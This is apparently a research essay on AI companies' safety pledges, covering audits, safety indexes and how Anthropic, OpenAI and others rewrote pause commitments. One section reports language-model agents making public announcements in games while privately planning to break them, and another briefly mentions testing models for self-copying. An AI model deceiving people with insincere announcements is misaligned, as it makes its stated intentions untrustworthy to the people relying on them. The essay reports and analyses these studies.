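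In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. The models varied so much that one model's result is a poor guide to how another model, let alone a company, would behave.

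The models also responded inconsistently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which resembles the pattern Fernández Domingos and Han reported for people. When the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They also replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with P and Q. The model's choices varied with the story told about the race when P meant Safe but not when Q did, although the rules were identical. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. Because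 their race involves no promises, its relevance to promise-keeping is mostly as a warning about using language models as stand-ins for developers.

### Experiments with pledges

Economists have studied pledges for decades with public-good games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping the money and letting others pay. Safety research that protects every developer has a similar structure.

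Pledges seem to work well when they bind everyone. Kurzban et al. (2001) describe experiments by Chen and Komorita (1994) in which players pledged part of their money before contributing. In one version, a pledge also committed the rest of the group to the same amount, so nobody could exploit a generous player. Players in that version contributed up to 73% of their money. Because they couldn't break their pledges, the result shows that they were willing to make promises that also bound others, but not whether they would have kept promises they could break. This arrangement is closer to Gan's common rule for all labs than to a company's own safety policy.

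The evidence on pledges that players can break is less clear. Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, call earlier findings inconclusive, though some studies find a benefit. Bazart, Lefebvre and Rosaz found that promises increased contributions in a repeated game and may have countered the usual decline over time. Carlsson, Ek and Lange, in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, found that non-binding pledges improved groups' chances of reaching a threshold when they didn't know exactly where it was, particularly if the smallest contribution determined the whole group's result. In that situation, a player gains little by giving more than the others, so it helps to know what they intend to give. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a similar use for pledges at intermediate levels of risk.

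*Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026) is probably the laboratory study closest to a resource shock. Players in its public-good game made non-binding pledges, in some versions before they knew their costs of contributing. This uncertainty made players pledge more cautiously and could also affect how much they later contributed. Some groups had a review stage, modelled on the Paris climate agreement, in which players graded each other. Reviews led to larger pledges but not reliably to larger contributions. When players had pledged without knowing their costs, reviews increased contributions only in groups where everyone turned out to have the same costs.

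AI developers differ greatly in their money and chips, so the mixed groups are the better comparison. Koch and Lange (2022) hypothesised in the registration of their study, *Non-compliance and the voluntary provision of public goods*, that equal and certain costs would be crucial for getting people to keep their pledges. The graders also tended to judge players by how much they gave and ignore how much it had cost them. If the public judges developers this way, a company that cut its safety work because of a severe chip shortage would get the same blame as one that could easily have continued it.

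The comparison with a resource shock is still loose, because players knew when they pledged that their costs might turn out to be high. Public-good games also have no winner, and a player who breaks a pledge gains only the money they keep, so these experiments may understate the temptation to break a pledge in a race.

Some of the most detailed evidence on broken promises comes from language models. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play six standard games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement and then acted. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game:

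- Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where the lowest effort determined everyone's reward, but did so 62% of the time in one where a single volunteer had to pay to save the group.
- Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10% in a fishing game, where the lake collapses if the group catches too much, to 98.6% in a game where going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half the players go.
- GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its announcements in the first round of a public-good game, but only 1% by the ninth round.

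Some of these breaches were harmless or even helpful. In a game where diners split the bill, Llama models usually said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke their word 98.4% of the time and earned 2.99 points each. GPT-5.2 models broke their word almost as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00 points each. The number of broken promises therefore doesn't show whether anyone lost from them.

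In the games with the most breaches, more than 90% of breaches were already in the models' private plans. That suggests insincere announcements more than later changes of plan, although a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. For a company, the equivalent evidence would be internal documents from before the announcement. Shi and colleagues' models didn't play the role of AI developers, and each announcement covered a single round, so circumstances had little time to change before the models had to keep their promises.

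### The Intelligence Rising games

Simulation games are more realistic than these experiments but give researchers less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Three facilitators drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years, in which a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. The team can keep some of this secret.

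The facilitators are mostly pessimistic about promises. Company teams often stressed safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the final system jointly. In those games, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to defect. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final system a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

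Teams did sometimes pause before they reached the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often led to better outcomes. The contrast fits Han and colleagues' theoretical result that conditional safety works better when the prize is distant. In the games, an American election that moved power from Democrats to Republicans also usually damaged trust between governments and made existing agreements unreliable.

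The games also included something close to a resource shock. In about a third of the most recent ones, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly because of competition for chips. Such disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it and increased mistrust between teams. But a seizure of Taiwan also changes military and political relations, so these games can't isolate the effect of a chip shortage on promises.

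These impressions are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their memories aren't independent. They had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The races seen in most games therefore reflect the game's rules more than the behaviour of AI companies.

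It is hard to know which way the choice of players affected the results. Many worked in AI or were training to do so, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. These players might be expected to take more care than a typical executive, which makes their refusal to delay more striking. But a fictional disaster had no real consequences for them, and a player who broke a promise in the last turn had no reputation to protect afterwards. A controlled experiment would start many games from the same position, randomly add a slowdown agreement or a chip shortage to some, and record every team's choices as they made them.

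## What compliance audits of AI companies found

A compliance audit compares what companies did with what they promised. Auditors rarely see internal records, so they work mainly from what companies publish. The most systematic audit covers the 2023 White House commitments. A broader index grades the leading developers' safety practices, and a few journalists and researchers have checked individual promises.

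### Thirty indicators for eight promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using evidence that the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average company met 52% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
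|---|---:|---:|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

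Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies promised to protect them, partly by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To check such promises, Wang and colleagues collected each company's reports, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press coverage, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. They developed the criteria for a pass during the scoring, as they discovered disagreements between scorers. A company passed on this promise only if it restricted access to the weights themselves, since code and data are different assets.

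OpenAI passed because it had described an internal system that controls staff access to sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, failed because it mentioned access limits only for its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Anthropic also failed because its safety policy described tools for managing access but didn't specify that they covered weights. Anthropic is unlikely to let every employee copy its models, so its score of zero probably reflects the policy's wording more than the company's security.

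Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so the scores are reasonably consistent but depend partly on judgment. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

### What a pass or a fail can mean

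Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, but this is weak evidence of neglect. Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, because a rival could use a stolen copy, and a security reason to keep the details of that protection secret. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

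The low score for bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report flaws, is more worrying. Eight companies scored zero, even though a company that offers bounties has good reason to advertise them, since they work only if people know about them.

A company can also pass by publishing a claim that nobody has verified. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues knew about this conflict, but to treat every company alike, they credited any step that fitted a promise. They were stricter about the promise to share information. They rejected Meta's claim to have met it by publishing material about its models, because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

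Some promises didn't apply to every company. Eight of the 16 had flagship models that produced no audio or images, so they passed all four watermarking indicators by default. The other eight averaged 84%, which is the best result for any commitment. Palantir, a data-analysis company, doesn't appear to train frontier models, and for that reason it passes all three model-weight indicators in the detailed scores. Those passes would make the average 23%, but the published average is 17%, which is only possible if Palantir scored zero.

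Wang and colleagues passed OpenAI on its bug bounty promise because they judged that the bounty covered problems with its models. An earlier article, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that the bounty excluded such problems. He also thought the promise was so vague that a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

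The two checks had more similar results on red-teaming. The White House text lists a model's ability to copy itself among the risks companies should test for. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested for this, and both failed Wang and colleagues' indicator for covering the listed risks. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a step towards self-copying.

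### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Apple, the only company to sign in 2024, scored 13%. The first group's extra time explains little of its lead over the second, since both had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises better suited the first group's existing business.

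Six of the seven early signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. These six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large developer that has the resources to document its safety work. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, which are worth about 7 percentage points.

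The public-reporting scores come closest to showing an effect of competition. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five published the promised safety evaluations, which had to cover severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. The audit can't confirm why, but a plausible reason for the difference is that publicizing a model's abilities attracts customers, while publicizing its dangers may drive them away.

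The audit also cannot show how any company responded to a shortage or a rival's advance. It has a single cut-off date, so a company that had just abandoned a practice would look the same as one that had never started it. To detect a response, auditors would have to score the same indicators before and after the event and compare affected companies with unaffected ones.

### The AI Safety Index

Grading companies repeatedly can at least show whether they change. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of an index that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, produces to put public pressure on AI companies. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. It also surveyed the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese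 developer Z.ai responded.

Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They could give each indicator as much weight as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six areas. The table combines these results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July of that year, and with the December 2025 grades:

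| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
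| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

In the December edition, the institute called the companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). By July 2026, it had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Anthropic had replaced its promise with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and one reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause terms. All four companies had also reversed bans on military use of their models since 2024.

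The overall scores hardly register this retreat. Six of the seven companies with scores in both July editions did better in 2026, including all four that had weakened their pause pledges. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Safety frameworks are one area of six, so if reviewers lowered a company's grade there by a full letter, its overall score would fall by only:

1/6 ≈ 0.17

Modest improvements elsewhere could easily make up for that. More fundamentally, the reviewers grade how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it kept its word. DeepSeek got a failing grade even though it didn't sign the Seoul commitments and so couldn't break them. Comparisons between editions are also rough, because for 2026 the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

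Mistral, a French developer, disputed its last-place ranking, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises developers that release their models' weights. Mistral releases weights so that customers can add their own safety controls, and it thinks outsiders can hold open models to account more easily. The objection is partly justified for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from training a model to drop its safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since developers of open models can write one too.

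The graders' neutrality is also open to doubt. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward cooperation with the institute's own projects, namely replying to its survey and supporting its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true and often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

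### Safety frameworks due under the Seoul commitments

Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, five of them have published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai and Mistral still hadn't done so by June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but no outsider has confirmed this.

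xAI's case depends on how strictly one reads the promise. The company had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and planned to replace it within three months. The version that the institute cites is dated 20 August 2025, which is about three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the original one. "Late" is probably the fairest verdict.

Rivals released new models throughout this period, so a rival's release close to a missed deadline would be weak evidence that competition caused the delay. None of the three companies appears to have blamed competition, and the two that published nothing may have had other reasons. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risk "distraction tactics" that help large companies shut out smaller ones. Reviewers criticised Z.ai for leaving safety strategy to government guidance, although its chief executive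 signed the statement against superintelligence.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind face some of the most intense competition in the industry, and all three published frameworks, which is evidence that competition alone doesn't stop companies from complying. But a company can publish a framework without slowing its research, so the Seoul deadline was an easy test of compliance. The ban on developing models with unacceptable risks would be a much harder test.

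### Late reports, outside access and short tests

Developers usually publish a model card or system card that describes a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. These reports are most useful when they are released with the model, because customers and regulators can then see the results before the model is widely used. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card.

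The two releases were about three weeks apart, which is consistent with rivals hurrying to keep up with each other, but neither company gave that reason. Google said its model was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations show how a company can narrow a reporting promise by deciding which releases it covers.

The dispute over access for Britain's AI Safety Institute is harder to judge, because nobody has published exactly what the companies promised. In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The following spring, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised reporting by Politico that only Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-release access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

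Readers of the newsletter questioned whether the companies had ever made a firm commitment. One argued the companies had probably reached an informal agreement and then broken its spirit, since none denied the promise when journalists asked. Another thought the agreement might have covered only a general discussion of safety testing at the summit. Without a text of the agreement, we can't say that any company broke a specific promise.

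Companies gave mixed reasons. Anthropic, which had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. Unnamed sources at AI companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases. The worry about slower releases was the closest anyone came to citing competition. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 less than three weeks before Claude 3 came out, but no one at Anthropic linked the two.

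Google DeepMind faced the same rivals and still gave access, so competition can't be the whole explanation. It is based in London, which may have made cooperation easier or refusal more awkward. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing information with government.

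Outside testing can also come too late to affect how a company uses a model internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their tests only "after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose when external tests took place relative to internal use, so others may have done the same or worse.

Reports of shortened testing are more serious because they concern the work that safety promises are meant to guarantee. OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. A whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process," and said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

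OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. It may have fixed the date and rushed the tests to upstage Google, though the whistleblower's quoted remarks don't mention Google. The remarks suggest that the launch date determined how long the tests could take, when OpenAI should have set the date according to how long the tests needed. The White House commitments required companies to test major models but set no minimum time, so OpenAI could run its tests in a week and still claim to have kept its promise.

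## How developers rewrote their safety frameworks

A developer that finds a promise too demanding can also rewrite it. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and kept the older ones online, so outsiders can trace what happened to its best-known promise, the pledge to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have fewer versions, but like Anthropic, they have added provisions that depend on what rivals do.

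### The pause pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which set the safeguards required for a given degree of danger. Models in 2023 needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a dangerous model but could not yet put the required safeguards in place.

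This promise was almost entirely unilateral. Its one exception let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Even in 2023, though, the company's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

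Version 2.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, from October 2024, set out what the company would do if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. It could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, for any other model that became as capable, until its security was good enough.

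A footnote extended the exception from a rogue state to any careless competitor. If another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to a danger that already existed. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote came 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pause pledge.

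Other edits in this period had little to do with rivals. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits to four lapses in the policy's first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In three of the four cases it responded by changing the policy, and it doubled the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It said it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed tests, which is plausible.

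The next two edits look more substantive. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month, so it relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it. Its stated reason, in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the main danger came from many users reaching an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was a likelier route to that than theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion a year earlier, when the standard was not about to take effect.

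### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces this general commitment with a list of the company's own plans and a list of its recommendations for the whole industry.

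The gap between the two lists depends on the danger. Anthropic's commitments are firmest for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, where it already has safeguards. It plans to keep its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. Its commitments are softest, and the gap much wider, for models that could automate AI research, where a pause would be most likely. The industry standard for these models calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models for dangerous goals, and publish the results. It "broadly" expects to lead the industry in such practices, but doesn't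 guarantee safety.

Anthropic kept many of the procedures around its old promise. A named officer still oversees the policy, staff can still report violations anonymously, and the board must still approve changes. The rewrite added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". It also introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which the company must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a sufficiently advanced model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

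The reports also include a provision that replaces the old footnote. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already make the world dangerous, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with its competitors', explain how that comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the argument plays a major role. The footnote only required Anthropic to acknowledge the risk and lobby, so the procedure is now stricter, although the duty it qualifies has mostly gone.

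Anthropic has a good early record on its softer goals. By April 2026, it had launched its security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had promised that the system would match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme. However, Anthropic graded its own results, and it had chosen goals that it considered achievable and that didn't require it to stop anything.

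### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix to version 3.0. The duties to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Once Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, the appendix works as follows:

1. Anthropic asks whether any competitor will soon have one too. If it has clear evidence that none will, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
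2. If competitors are close, Anthropic asks whether all of them can make such an argument about their own models. If it has strong evidence that they can, it must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
3. If even one close competitor can't make the argument, or the evidence is unclear, the appendix imposes no delay.

Another provision, which covers models of any capability, requires Anthropic to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

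The table compares Anthropic's duties under three versions, for a model dangerous enough to trigger the strictest rules in each and without adequate safeguards:

| Competitors | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None close | Pause | Pause, or use equivalent temporary measures | Delay while a significant lead lasts |
| Close, all with strong safeguards | Pause | Pause, or use equivalent temporary measures | Delay until safeguards match theirs |
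| Close, at least one without them | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards, with public acknowledgement | No duty to delay |

The bottom row describes a race. Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, two of them careful and one careless. The careless company releases Anthropic from its duty to delay, however careful the other two are. If all four companies adopted the same appendix, none would have to delay on account of the others before all four had produced strong evidence of safety. That resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both racing and mutual restraint can last. The appendix could help sustain restraint once companies are practising it, but it doesn't require any of them to start.

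The first duty also has a built-in time limit, because a delay uses up the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to complete its safeguards, the duty would end before they were ready.

Uncertainty favours Anthropic in both cases. The first duty applies only if the company has "clear evidence" that nobody is close, and the second only if it has "strong evidence" about every close competitor. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgment. AI companies closely guard details of unreleased models, so it will probably lack this evidence most of the time.

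### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could pause even when the appendix didn't require it. In July, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this statement, because it only expresses willingness. But the company does sometimes act without an obligation. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported such a pause in November.

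Version 3.2 strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 is more mixed. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons previously covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. It now covers models that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so a model must do more to cross it. But the weapon now has to threaten only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it.

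The most consequential edits redefine the threshold for AI having automated AI research, because a model counts as "highly capable" only once it passes that threshold. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model passed if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this test with two alternatives, that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had plausibly helped to double the rate of progress.

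Anthropic illustrates doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two such years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81

In version 3.1, Anthropic compared actual progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, it also requires progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

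Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI, but AI keeps it at the earlier record of ninefold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, AI has doubled the rate. That satisfies the comparison in version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require progress to reach 81-fold a year (9 × 9). Version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration, whereas "could lead" was enough under version 3.1.

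Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives little reason to expect it. This explanation makes sense, and a model that could replace the whole research staff would still cross the threshold by the other route. But Anthropic would now have no duty to delay even if AI doubled the pace of research compared with what people would achieve alone. By Zhu's standard this is a material change, even though the commitment's wording is the same.

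Version 3.4 also entitles at least 200 employees to a completely unredacted Risk Report, rather than all staff with regular clearance. In return, Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. The Techkoll article is weak evidence because an AI wrote it from the headline and introduction of the Financial Times report, and it doesn't establish that the appendix came into force.

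### Competitor clauses at other developers

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, it rated medium or lower, and to continue developing only those it rated high or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these ratings with two capability thresholds. A model with High capability, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could create new ways of causing severe harm, also needs them during development.

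The same revision introduced a competitor clause. If another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for that type of risk. It must meet several conditions first:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's system has changed the risk.
- It judges that its own adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
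- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which set no minimum level of protection and could apply before a rival had crossed a threshold. But the requirement to remain safer than the rival still permits large reductions. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2, OpenAI could fall to 3 and still meet it. The main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Several developers could also make the same error as the labs in Gan's model, each concluding that its own small reduction hardly matters even though the reductions together would.

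OpenAI's clause lets it relax its requirements once it has confirmed that a rival is careless, whereas the first part of Anthropic's appendix imposes a duty to delay only when Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals. When nobody knows how careful a rival is, which is common, OpenAI's requirements stay in force and Anthropic's duty to delay does not take effect.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind introduced a provision that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development or take further steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. In February 2025, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. This caveat is broader than OpenAI's clause because Google DeepMind didn't specify what a rival must do or which conditions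 would limit its response.

Meta's February 2025 framework made its pledge depend on competitors in a less obvious way. Meta promised to stop developing a model that presented a critical risk, but measured risk by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released something equally dangerous, Meta's model might not meet that test, and the promise to stop might not apply. xAI's August 2025 framework relied more on test scores. For instance, xAI aimed to have its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. Competitors' actions have less effect on a commitment with a fixed threshold, although xAI can still change the threshold.

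Anthropic added its footnote first, in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their provisions within six months. The companies may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion separately. When Anthropic made its pause pledge depend on rivals in 2026, it was following an industry trend that it had helped to start.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan made a similar point about competitors. Anthropic adds that the problem of pausing alone "has not yet arisen" in practice, but that it wanted to prepare.

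The effect of a pause depends on how rivals respond. In Gan's model they slow down too, so a lone pledge removes some of the danger. If they carried on as before, it might remove almost none. The defence also assumes that Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by intensifying the race. The company has an obvious interest in believing this, though it could still be true.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) points out that it could have defined the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5, which were still largely blank, in a way that made them easy to meet. That would have kept the old promise in name while requiring very little of the company. Rewriting the promise openly was more honest, and it let critics see exactly what Anthropic had removed.

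Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and others reply that people had relied on the promise. Anthropic's own account partly supports this. The company credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and says its principles helped inform early AI policy. Anthropic withdrew the pledge after receiving these benefits but before the pledge had required it to pause, which is the order of events that makes a promise time-inconsistent.

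Critics also argue that a promise dropped once it becomes a burden gives rivals no reason to reciprocate. A competitor considering restraint needs to know whether Anthropic would hold back when doing so hurt its business, and the rewrite makes it harder to believe that Anthropic would. The competitor could also expect Anthropic to rewrite the appendix if following it ever hurt the business.

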